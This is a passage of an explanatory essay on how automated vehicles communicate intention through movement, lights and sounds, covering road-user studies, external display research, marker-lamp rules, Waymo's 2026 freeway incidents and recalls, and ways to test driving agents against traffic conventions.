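In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, since a robot that can work out how to make its true goal look likely can do the same for a false one. To tell legible movements from deceptive ones on the road, a designer can ask whether a movement would still work if the other driver knew the car's plan. Backing up to let someone go first would work even better if that driver knew the car was going to wait. A car that edges forward as if to go,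 but will stop for anyone who keeps coming, can win priority only from drivers who don't know it will stop.

When a car edges forward to test whether another driver is paying attention, the movement is an accurate signal if the car is ready to go as soon as the driver slows. If the car has already decided to wait, the movement misleads an attentive driver into braking unnecessarily.

Drivers also adapt to a car that tries to influence them, and its influence can fade. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb and colleagues had 30 people repeatedly meet an autonomous car that tried to make them slow down, on a highway, at an intersection or at a roundabout. By the last encounter, participants passed the car significantly more often than at first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The researchers then built a planner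 that predicts how people will adapt, and found that it kept its influence better over more than 25 encounters. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the influence had faded. If drivers had learned that the car's moves were bluffs, a planner that kept them yielding would be preventing a reasonable response.

### Which movements people read as yielding

In one study, drivers on German motorways kept verbal diaries of lane changes. Lee and Domeyer report in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* that 42% of the communication in the diaries consisted of implicit cues such as movement along or across the lane, 13% of explicit signals such as indicators, and 45% of context such as the spacing between vehicles. Because these are drivers' own accounts, they show what people notice and remember rather than everything that affects them.

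**Braking.** In a British experiment by Yang and colleagues (2024, not the Tsinghua study), one participant drove in a simulator while another walked in a linked one. Drivers tended to decide either early or late, rarely in between. The timing and strength of their braking together affected how purposefully pedestrians crossed. Drivers also braked harder and came closer at zebra crossings than at unmarked ones. A late, hard stop may therefore be normal at a zebra crossing and alarming elsewhere, so a vehicle can't rely on braking the same way everywhere.

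Very brief braking may have no effect. In a Dutch driving simulator, Mohammad and colleagues (2024) had an automated vehicle slow down briefly to show its intention to a driver who was thinking of overtaking. Lee and Domeyer report that these "nudges" changed neither the gaps drivers accepted nor how fast they responded, perhaps because people couldn't perceive them. This is plausible because the braking would barely change the car's position. If a car 100 metres away brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, then one second after the braking ends it is only 1.25 metres farther away than it would otherwise have been. A driver might not see a change that small, even if it is obvious in the vehicle's log.

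**Stopping distance.** A car that stops well short of a crossing has to brake sooner, which makes its slowing easier for a pedestrian to see. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² to stop one metre before the crossing is still doing 9.2 m/s when it is 15 metres away. If it brakes at the same rate to stop six metres before the crossing, it has slowed to 7.3 m/s by that point. It then has five more metres to cover when it sets off again, which takes about half a second at its normal speed.

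**Lateral position.** The drivers in the British simulator moved towards the pedestrian when they were yielding and away when they weren't, perhaps to leave more room for someone they were about to pass. But at a narrowing, a driver who pulls over to make room for an oncoming car is usually yielding. Moving aside can therefore mean opposite things to a pedestrian and to an oncoming driver. The experiment recorded what drivers did, so a designer can use it to judge how informative the movement could be, but pedestrians may not have learned to read it.

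Position in the road also affected who went first in recordings of German junctions where the vehicle from the right has priority. Zhang and Theisen found that drivers and cyclists were more likely to give up their priority if they were turning right, had arrived later, or met someone close to the centre of the road. Others may therefore yield to a vehicle that waits too far forward, even if it was not meant to go first.

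**Driving style.** In a Chinese simulator study by Pan and Shi, drivers who met more aggressive automated vehicles followed at a greater distance and kept closer to the edge of the road. Aggressive driving can evidently gain a vehicle more space, but perhaps by making people wary of it.

The right moment for a cue depends on when people are exchanging information. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed encounters between American drivers and pedestrians and found a two-way exchange of cues in 60% of them, usually near the beginning. Later, only one of the two was signalling. A vehicle that makes its first clear movement at the end may miss the part of the encounter when people respond to each other.

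### A car with no visible driver

Pedestrians might read the same movement differently if nobody seems to be driving. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this on the Stanford campus in 2015 by hiding a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. The driver could see out through thin black fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car carried fake sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

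The researchers filmed 67 people who met the car, 49 at a crosswalk by the exit of a car park and 18 at a traffic circle used mostly by cyclists. A coordinator radioed the driver so the car would reach the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

On the first day the hidden driver drove cautiously. On the second day the driver approached faster, stopped later and, after a full stop, briefly started moving again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Some people stopped or slowed down when this happened. One said they had waited to see what the car would do, begun to cross, and stopped again when it seemed about to set off. Two people, both on the second day, walked around the car instead of in front of it and looked for a driver to clear up the confusion.

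The other 65 crossed without obviously avoiding the car. Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians can manage without a substitute for a driver's gaze as long as the car moves as they expect. That fits the finding from ordinary crossings that people seldom use explicit signals. But the study had no comparison car with a visible driver. It also doesn't report how many people met the car each day, so readers can't calculate the effect of the jerky driving. Stanford pedestrians may also be unusually relaxed about new technology. One admitted that a human driver who crept forward like that would have annoyed them much more.

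Later versions of the experiment suggest that people often don't notice the missing driver. In a Dutch study of cyclists by Berge and colleagues, 30% noticed it unprompted, but 98% said they had noticed it after the experimenters raised the subject. In a German study by Harkin and colleagues, only 18.7% of pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified the vehicle as automated. Participants still started crossing sooner in front of the automated vehicle than in front of a conventional one, and turned to look at the automated one more often. Lee and Domeyer conclude from studies like these that when automated vehicles move like other vehicles, people treat them much the same, though some differences remain.

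The Dutch overtaking study used the same programmed movements for vehicles presented as automated and as human-driven, and found no difference in how drivers behaved. Experiments that tell people beforehand about automated vehicles find a difference more often, so some of the caution researchers have measured may come from the briefing.

Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) found in *I, AV* that some pedestrians still gestured to a car when they could see that its driver's seat looked empty, apparently to thank it or to show that they wanted to cross.

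### What clearer movement costs

Braking early to show a pedestrian that the car will yield takes longer than braking late. A car at 10 m/s that brakes evenly at 3 m/s² needs 17 metres to stop. At 1.5 m/s² it needs 33 metres and reaches the same stopping point 1.7 seconds later. If the pedestrian understands the signal and sets off at least 1.7 seconds sooner, the car can drive on no later than if it had braked late. If the pedestrian was only waiting for a friend, the car slowed unnecessarily.

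Exaggerating a movement can also reduce safety margins. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to their scene, the most legible path ran closer to the obstacle than people would expect, because that made the goal clearer. A vehicle should therefore exaggerate its movements only within the limits set by its safety rules.

People who expect normal driving may look for another explanation when a car does something odd. Suppose a pedestrian considers three possibilities: the car will yield (45%), keep going (45%) or park (10%). The car then brakes unusually early, as do 5% of drivers who yield, 1% of those who keep going and 10% of those looking for a parking space. The pedestrian now puts the probability of yielding at 61% and of parking at 27%. A designer who left parking out of the model would put yielding at 83%. Dragan and Srinivasa found this problem when observers decided that the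 robot was going for neither object.

Exaggerating a movement doesn't always make its goal clearer. If a robot reaches for the middle object of three, swinging to either side suggests it is reaching for one of the others, so the direct path is the most legible. Similarly, a car taking the middle exit of a junction can't make its intention clearer by drifting to one side.

How a movement looks also depends on where the observer is. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa noted that earlier motion planners assumed an observer who could see everything, whereas a real observer's viewpoint biases what they perceive. An oncoming driver can easily see a car move sideways but finds it hard to judge its speed. A pedestrian watching from a side street can easily judge the car's speed but finds it hard to see it move sideways.

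On a busy street, several people may interpret the same movement differently. Pulling towards the kerb before a narrowing signals to an oncoming driver that a car will yield. But a pedestrian on that kerb may think the car is stopping for them and step out, while the driver behind may think it is parking and start to overtake, into the path of the oncoming car.

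## Showing intention through lights, sounds and text

A car stopped at the narrowing may be waiting for the oncoming driver or about to set off, and while it stands still, its movement can't show which. A human driver could wave, but an automated vehicle would need lights, symbols, text or sounds addressed to people outside it, which researchers call external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs). *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications about eHMIs from 2014 to 2025.

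### What to display

A display can show the vehicle's mode, for example with a lamp that lights up during automated driving. This information is true for everyone who sees it, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle will yield. It also helps people who like to push in spot the cars that are likely to brake for them.

A display can instead show the vehicle's intention, such as "I am giving way". This is what a pedestrian most needs to know, but the message has to match what the vehicle does next.

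People also want to know whether a vehicle has noticed them. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe a survey of 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland about slow driverless shuttles in *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* Respondents gave their highest rating to a message confirming that the shuttle had detected them. But a vehicle can detect someone and still keep going, so anyone who takes "detected" to mean "yielding" may step out in front of it.

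Finally, a display can give advice, such as "Walk". This is easy to understand, but a vehicle controls only its own movement. A pedestrian who obeys the sign on a stopped car may walk into the next lane, where another driver hasn't stopped. Someone else may also think the advice is meant for them. Tran and colleagues found broad agreement in reviews of the field that displays should describe the vehicle rather than instruct people, although pedestrians in some experiments preferred instructions.

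### Choosing a medium

The table shows how many publications in the review covered each medium, with its main advantage and drawback.

| Medium | Publications | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 163 | Can be visible from all sides | People have to learn what the patterns mean |
| Screens and panels | 153 | Text and symbols can give the message directly | Hard to read from far away; some messages don't carry across languages and cultures |
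| Sounds | 44 | Reach people who can't see the vehicle or aren't looking | Hard to hear in traffic; everyone nearby hears them |
| Projections on the road | 37 | Can mark the vehicle's path or a place to cross | Hard to see in bad weather or strong light |
| Phones and worn devices | 27 | Can address one person | That person has to carry the device |

Text on a vehicle is hard to read from a distance. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles*, cite a calculation that letters have to be about 15 cm tall to be readable from 30 metres. A car braking evenly from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop for a pedestrian, so it will already be braking when the pedestrian can first read letters of that size.

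Most researchers have designed for pedestrians, who feature in 424 of the publications, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists. Designers therefore have much less research to draw on for a display at the narrowing, where the other party is a driver. Only 13 publications examined how a display can address one particular road user.

### Virtual reality and hidden drivers

The review sorts publications by topic rather than experimental method, so it gives no figure for how many used virtual reality or a hidden driver. But Tran and colleagues consider small virtual-reality studies of pedestrians crossing in front of cars a saturated area of research. Only 10 publications focused on real deployments or on-road tests.

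Virtual reality studies tend to produce clear results in favour of displays, while studies with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more mixed results. One possible reason is that laboratory researchers usually record reaction times and errors, while those who test prototypes in traffic often rely on people's ratings.

Instructions can also make a display look more effective than it would be on the street. *eHMI for All* (2026) told pedestrians in advance that one of the vehicles would stop for them. This is reasonable for testing how people understand a display, but it can't show how the display affects someone who doesn't know whether a car will stop.

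Merat and colleagues report that projections, directed lamps and light bands all led people in virtual reality to start crossing sooner, with little difference between the designs. In another of their experiments, when a car slowed for pedestrians, 51% of those who crossed did so before it began to brake, 18% while it was braking and 31% after it had stopped. A display could save the most time for those who waited for the car to stop.

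Virginia Tech's transport institute (VTTI, 2022) tested displays on real vehicles with hidden drivers, as in the Stanford experiment. A solid light meant the vehicle was driving, a light moving inwards meant it was yielding, and a blinking light meant "ready". *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) External Communication on Vulnerable Road User* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants found it hard to follow the lights on two vehicles at once. They often concentrated on the vehicle that seemed more dangerous, and missed the short "ready" signal while turning to look at the other.

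### One signal with two meanings

Lee and colleagues asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 6, how well ten signals conveyed three messages. These are the average ratings for four of the signals.

| Signal | "I am giving way" | "I am in automated mode" | "I will start moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light band pulsing fast | 4.58 | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Light band pulsing fast, with fast beeps | 4.57 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
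| Light band pulsing slowly | 3.93 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Flashing headlights | 4.18 | 1.82 | 3.39 |

The fast pulse with beeps had the highest rating of the ten signals for "I will start moving" and nearly tied for the highest for "I am giving way". A pedestrian who sees it on a stopped car could step out just as the car sets off.

The study was small, and a technical fault lost some answers. Ratings of the signals for "I am giving way" did not differ to a statistically significant degree. When participants chose between pairs of signals, flashing headlights ranked first for that message, but not significantly ahead of the fast pulse with or without beeps.

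Participants also judged the signals without any traffic around them. Lee and colleagues suggest that people took the fast pulse to mean the vehicle was about to change its behaviour. A pedestrian can work out what this signal means if a moving car shows it and then brakes. When the car is stationary, there is no movement to help them interpret the signal, although a display is most useful then.

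### Two lanes with different messages

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a pedestrian sees more than one display. In virtual reality, 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of automated cars travelling at 14 km/h. Some cars displayed instructions ("Walk" or "Stop") and others displayed their current action ("Braking" or "Driving"). In some scenes, the cars in only one lane yielded.

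The researchers counted a person as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the cars that weren't yielding and also unusually little time waiting for them. In one scenario, only the far-lane cars yielded.

| Near-lane cars, not yielding | Far-lane cars, yielding | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| No display | "Walk" | 53% |
| No display | "Braking" | 11% |
| "Stop" | "Walk" | 47% |
| "Driving" | "Walk" | 9% |

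"Driving" may have helped because it clearly describes the car displaying it. "Stop" and "Walk" are contradictory instructions to the same person, who may follow the wrong one.

Descriptions weren't always safer than instructions, though. When cars in both lanes had displays but only the near-lane cars yielded, "Braking" on the near cars misled about 30% of people, while "Walk" misled only 4%. Designers therefore have to test a display alongside the displays on other vehicles.

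After the researchers adjusted for other factors, people misled by a far-lane display had about five times the odds of clearing the near lane less than 1.5 seconds before a car arrived. Being misled didn't necessarily mean nearly being hit, however.

Displays in one lane reduced the average wait from 11.7 seconds to between 7.6 and 9.5. Displays in both lanes increased it to between 13.4 and 15.0. The average time between a person clearing the near lane and a car arriving fell from 2.6 seconds without displays to 2.0 or less with every combination. Measuring only waiting time would have made the single-lane displays look like a success and hidden the smaller safety margin.

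Participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions. Their preference is a poor guide to safety, because "Walk" misled many people when it appeared in only one lane.

### When display and movement disagree

*Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee, 2024) suggests that displays work best when they match the vehicle's movement. But a display adds the most information before the vehicle has visibly slowed, when a pedestrian can't yet check the message against the vehicle's movement. If the vehicle then changes its plan, perhaps because an ambulance is coming up behind, the pedestrian may already be in the road.

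A cautious designer could have the vehicle signal "giving way" only once it has started to brake. This would save pedestrians less time, but they could check the signal against the vehicle's movement. A front brake light, one of the designs in Tran and colleagues' review, works this way if it comes on only with the brakes, though pedestrians still couldn't tell from it whom the vehicle is slowing for.

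Pedestrians may stop checking whether a vehicle is braking once they trust its display. Suppose a "giving way" message is wrong once in every 1,000 times it appears, and a person crosses in front of such vehicles twice a day. That person has a 52% chance of seeing at least one wrong message within a year. People who also watch for braking will probably notice the error, but those who rely on the display alone may not. Lee reports that familiar displays speed up crossing decisions more than unfamiliar ones, so a wrong message may be more dangerous to people who have learned the display.

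Reliance on displays can also affect vehicles that don't have one. In the earlier example, a pedestrian who saw a car brake clearly at 40 metres was 80% sure that it would yield. Suppose some vehicles have a light that comes on whenever they yield, and pedestrians can't tell which vehicles have one. If 10% do, a pedestrian who sees a car brake without a light is still 78% sure that it will yield. If 90% do, the figure drops to 29%, because people have come to expect the light. Pedestrians would then no longer trust the braking of older cars, which don't have the light.

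Researchers have studied these problems relatively little. Tran and colleagues found 14 publications on failures, misleading signals and excessive trust, and 13 on familiarity and repeated exposure.

### What robotaxis display

The displays on working robotaxis are simpler than most that researchers have tried. According to Tran and colleagues, the American company Waymo put a dome of lights on the roof of its cars in 2020 to help riders find them. By 2023, the dome also showed symbols to warn others that a pedestrian was crossing or that passengers were getting in or out. It could also warn cyclists that a door was about to open, which they could not have known from the car's movement.

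Zoox, another American company, relies on coloured lights and ordinary indicators. The Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on how their cars move.

Companies also approach the horn differently. WeRide uses a conventional horn in line with local traffic culture, while Drive.ai worked on one that would sound more polite and suit the situation. Waymo has a separate melodic sound that helps riders with poor sight find their car. A company that exports a robotaxi would need to adapt how it uses the horn, since two short beeps that help drivers coordinate in Chennai could sound like a reprimand elsewhere.

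### Rules for marker lamps

Regulators have focused on lamps that mark automated driving, usually in turquoise or cyan. Lee and colleagues cite research that found cyan easy to see and distinguish from other colours. As of late 2026, the rules differ widely between countries.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has drafted a rule that would allow but not require steady cyan lamps. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the lamps would come on only when nobody in the car is expected to watch the road.

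Many other countries apply vehicle regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which is still working on one for these lamps. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft from a group of lighting experts, would make these automated driving system (ADS) lamps mandatory at the front and rear. In April, an industry paper opposed any requirement, citing safety and security concerns, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A more recent working draft covers only vehicles that have the lamps and tentatively allows countries to ban them.

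Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that China is banning turquoise self-driving lights. But Mercedes has permission to test turquoise lamps in Germany, according to Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*. Singapore's trial rules allow the authorities to require a distinctive light.

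A proposal to the UNECE in September gives three reasons for marker lamps: public acceptance, easier traffic management and enforcement, and a clear path for emergency vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), it would forbid the lamps from flashing or changing brightness, except to dim at night. That would rule out the slow pulse that participants in Lee and colleagues' study thought best conveyed automated mode. It would also stop manufacturers from using a pulse to show that the vehicle is yielding.

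Other lighting rules restrict how vehicles can show their intentions. American law limits the colours and flashing patterns of vehicle lamps, and a UNECE regulation lets vehicles project only white symbols onto the road.

### Whether displays are necessary

Supporters argue that displays fill a gap left by the missing driver. In Tran and colleagues' summary, supporters say that people want displays, and that displays can replace eye contact and help when people misjudge a vehicle's movement. Critics reply that people already rely mainly on movement, so there is little to replace. They add that displays compete for attention and that each manufacturer may choose a different design.

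The critics are probably right about most encounters. Human drivers rarely use explicit signals at crossings, and nearly everyone in the Stanford hidden-driver experiment crossed without one. In a virtual-reality experiment that Merat and colleagues describe, people crossed much the same way whether the driver was attentive, distracted or absent. But they felt less safe without an attentive driver, so a display might reassure people even where it doesn't change what they do.

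The supporters have a stronger case where movement gives no information, such as when two vehicles have both stopped or a passenger is about to open a door. People with poor sight may also need a sound. Tran and colleagues argue that designers should ask when a display is needed, by whom and in what form, rather than whether vehicles need one.

They also point out that indicators and brake lights were once optional additions to hand signals. Those lights work because nearly every car has them and they mean the same thing on each. A pulsing light has no such convention, and the draft marker-lamp rules would not create one because they cover only the vehicle's mode. An automated car that has stopped to let an oncoming driver through the narrowing will therefore have to rely on signals people already know. It could flash its headlights, but some drivers would take that as a claim to go first.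 Backing up a little would be clearer, provided nobody is close behind.

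## Testing whether an agent follows conventions on the road

Encounters on real roads show whether people read a car's movements as its designer predicted. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied such encounters in YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seats of self-driving cars. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos and found that the cars had particular trouble working out when to yield and when to go.

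### A family waves a car on

In one of the videos, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family begins to cross, the car starts moving again, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back seat rolls down the window and yells, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

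The car could have accepted the family's offer and driven past, or refused it by waiting until they had crossed, but it did part of each. A test that checked each action separately might well have passed the car, because stopping for pedestrians is reasonable and so is moving off when the road ahead is empty.

The videos can't show how often this happens, because enthusiasts decide what to film and post, and awkward moments may attract more viewers than smooth ones. The cars also ran software from 2023 or earlier, so current cars may behave differently. The study is still useful for deciding which failures a tester should look for.

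### Why people read a stop as a message

Engineers commonly program a vehicle to slow down or stop when its software is unsure what to do. From the outside, a car that has stopped for this reason looks just like one that is waiting for somebody.

Suppose the family at first thinks there is a 50% chance that the car is waiting for them. If 80% of drivers who wait for pedestrians would still be there after 11 seconds, but only 5% of drivers who stop for other reasons would, the family should by then be 94% sure that the car is waiting for them. The longer the car hesitated, the more reason they had to think it was inviting them to cross.

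*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how drivers combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. A stop can be any of these, depending on where it happens. A stop beside a pedestrian is an offer, but when a car stops in a moving lane, the drivers behind have to guess whether it has broken down, is letting someone out or has stopped for a danger they can't see. Hannah Pelikan, who studies how people interact with robots, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode".

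This doesn't mean cars should stop less often. A stationary car does less harm than a moving one if the software has misjudged the situation, and the family was in danger only when the car set off again. But once a car has stopped beside people who may want to cross, it should stay there until they have crossed or clearly declined.

### Four-way stops, shuttle buses and delivery robots

Brown has also filmed self-driving cars in the United States, where many junctions have a stop sign on every approach and drivers go roughly in order of arrival. Stockholm University reports that the cars stop and then take a very long time to set off. When they do, another car sometimes sets off at the same moment, and the self-driving car stops again. Human drivers can't tell whether it is going.

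Slow reactions make these false starts more likely. Suppose two drivers have both stopped, don't know whose turn it is, and each set off at a random moment in the next four seconds. Both will set off in about 23% of encounters if each needs half a second to notice that the other has moved, and in about 44% if each needs a full second. People do better because they don't choose at random. Brown points out that they watch for a car that creeps forward or slows slightly, and act on it at once. He doesn't report how often the automated cars fail, so the failure rate still needs to be measured.

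Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them from several angles. The researchers look through the recordings for moments when an interaction goes wrong, then annotate what each party did. Stopping suddenly may be technically safest for a bus, but it confuses and frustrates people in a hurry. Pelikan adds that a vehicle should notice when people make room for it and accelerate quickly to use the opening. A test should therefore check whether the vehicle uses the room people give it, as well as whether it yields to them.

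In a 2024 study of delivery robots on pavements, Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti found that the robots got through busy streets largely because people made way for them. The robot's own log might still show a trip without incident, so a tester needs cameras that also film the people around the robot to find out who adapted to whom.

### Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026

More recent evidence comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. The company describes what happened in the spring in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, and news reports cover the autumn.

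| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 cars; freeway rides resume from 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
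| 6 November | A car tries to pass patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the encounter with the patrol cars also contributed to the order (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that it has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluates its performance (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state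 freeways*, 2026).

Patrol cars on Interstate 280 were conducting a traffic break when a Waymo car tried to go round them. In a traffic break, one or more police cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). This opens a gap in traffic so that others can remove debris or clear an accident. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to make it slow down.

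The recall for junctions where people direct traffic by hand followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall. It was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

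The cars have made a similar mistake with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that on 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo changed the software that autumn, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. Most of the violations it is examining came after the update, according to Claims Journal.

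In the cases involving the family, the officer and the bus, the car responded to people at first but then went too soon. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing van assumes the instruction to wait still holds. An agent needs the same kind of memory, and a test that ends as soon as the car stops can't show whether the agent has it.

### Misreading people and missing cones

Most of the freeway incidents were not failures to read another driver or a pedestrian. The evidence supports a rough division.

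| Case | What went wrong | Probable kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps | The cars didn't recognise closure signs | Perception; a map of planned closures would also have helped |
| Bay Area cones, 18 May | The cars didn't recognise the construction zone, or gave priority to avoiding another hazard | Perception or priorities |
| Traffic break | The car tried to pass police who were holding traffic back | Reading people |
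| Hand-directed junction | The car didn't stay stopped | Remembering an instruction |
| Family at the kerb | The car ignored a wave, then moved as they crossed | Reading people |

California's order is therefore weak evidence that self-driving cars can't cope with social conventions, because the incidents behind it were mostly failures of other kinds. An agent that knew every convention would still have driven into the Phoenix construction zones if it hadn't recognised the signs. Similarly, the University of Copenhagen describes self-driving cars in San Francisco that stopped in fog, which is very common there, and blocked the road. This caused a social problem for other drivers, but better sensing might have prevented it.

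The division isn't always clear. The gap between two traffic cones may be wide enough for a car, but drivers stay out of the closed lane because they know what the workers who placed the cones meant. A self-driving car could detect every cone correctly and still treat the gap as a way through.

On Interstate 280, the software may have failed to identify the police cars, or it may have identified them and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. Film alone can't show which happened, but an investigator with the software's log can correct the perception data by hand and run the decision again. If the simulated car then stays behind the police, perception was at fault. If it still tries to pass, the software either doesn't treat the weaving as a signal to stay back or gives that signal lower priority than something else.

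Waymo's June update helped its cars recognize construction zones and raised the priority of those zones over other hazards. It also made the cars respond better to emergency vehicles, but only when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. The update may therefore not help with a traffic break on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

### What a crash record measures

Waymo says its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles, over the miles they have driven with no one at the wheel. Potter reports both figures in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

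Such a percentage is more precise when it is based on more crashes. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the automated cars had 5, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 88% to 98%. With 20 expected crashes and 1 observed, it would run from 72% to nearly 100%. Either result would be a large improvement if the human figure comes from similar roads and is based on the same way of counting crashes.

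The crash record is consistent with the ban. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury, so they don't change either percentage. The family's jump back onto the pavement wouldn't change them either.

With a crash record, as with the joint score in the cooking game, the agent gets credit for what other people do. The officer on Interstate 280 forced the Waymo car to slow down, and the family got out of the way.

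The eleven freeway episodes in 40 days, about two a week, came after a software update meant to prevent them, though Waymo described them as largely isolated. Their recurrence is the best argument for the DMV's decision. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and the number of freeway miles driven would show whether Waymo's cars do so more often. A regulator needn't wait for that comparison when the mistake endangers people standing in the road.

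Safety and social fit need separate scores. A combined score would let an excellent crash record make up for blocking junctions, or smooth merging make up for leaving dangerously small gaps. Social fit can also affect safety later, for instance if people learn to push in front of cautious cars.

### Testing on video first

Tests on recorded video are much cheaper than tests with real vehicles, and they can rule out a model that misinterprets traffic scenes. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines language models that take video as input. One clip shows a motorbike riding against the traffic, directly towards the car with the camera. When prompted to describe the clip in detail, a model called CrashChat reported a busy street with various vehicles and people but missed the motorbike. The paper also discusses the risk of the opposite error,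 in which a model reports that a car is swerving when it is driving straight. A vehicle that acted on such a report might brake for no reason visible to others.

*Robusto-2* (2026) compares people with models that take both images and text, using driving clips from Lima and New York. Having two cities makes it possible to look for knowledge that holds in only one of them. But the clips last only five seconds, less than half as long as the car stood beside the family. For some questions, the prompt also tells the models to rely only on what is in the frames. That is a fair test of perception, but drivers learn conventions from earlier encounters, and a five-second clip can't show which car usually goes first where a road in Lima narrows.

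EgoNormia, a benchmark from 2025, tests norms more directly. A model is shown first-person video of everyday situations and must give the most appropriate action and the reason for it. In the original study, which tested models of early 2025, the best model scored 45% and people scored 92%. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that gap is a poor guide to how they would perform.

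A perfect score on a video benchmark doesn't show that a car will act in time. A model's answer, "let the other driver go", may be correct, but if it comes two seconds after that driver has given up and waved the car through, the car has still caused a delay. The questions also have fixed answers, so they don't test how the model responds when the car's own movement changes what the other person does next.

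### Which encounters to stage

A tester can re-create the incidents above on a closed track, using trained drivers and pedestrians because they can respond to the car, unlike people in a recording. Dummies can replace them wherever a mistake could injure someone.

Each test encounter needs a counterpart that looks similar but calls for a different response. Otherwise, a car that always stopped would pass most of the tests.

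| Encounter | Competent response | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A family at the kerb waves the car on | Drive past promptly, or wait until they have crossed | They wave, then step out anyway |
| Another car reaches a four-way stop just before this one | Let it go, then follow without delay | Its driver waves this car ahead |
| An oncoming driver slows and pulls over before a narrowing | Go through | The driver slows for a pothole and keeps coming |
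| An officer stops the car, then a van hides the officer for five seconds | Stay stopped | The officer waves the car on just before the van passes |
| A school bus keeps its stop arm out after the last child has crossed | Wait until the arm goes in | A bus stands at the kerb with its arm in |
| Patrol cars with their lights on weave across all lanes | Slow down and stay behind | A patrol car with its lights on pulls over and leaves a lane free |
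| Cones close a lane but leave a gap as wide as a car | Stay out | A road worker beckons the car through |

The tester should vary details such as how long the van hides the officer, how fast the patrol cars weave and how far apart the cones stand. For example, a car that stays stopped when the officer is hidden for five seconds may set off when the officer is hidden for eight.

Competent drivers would disagree about the right response to some encounters. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light, or if the police send it down a detour that leads to a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Before running such a test, the designer should ask experienced local drivers and the police how the car should respond. If they disagree, the designer should record what the car did without marking it right or wrong.

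### What to measure
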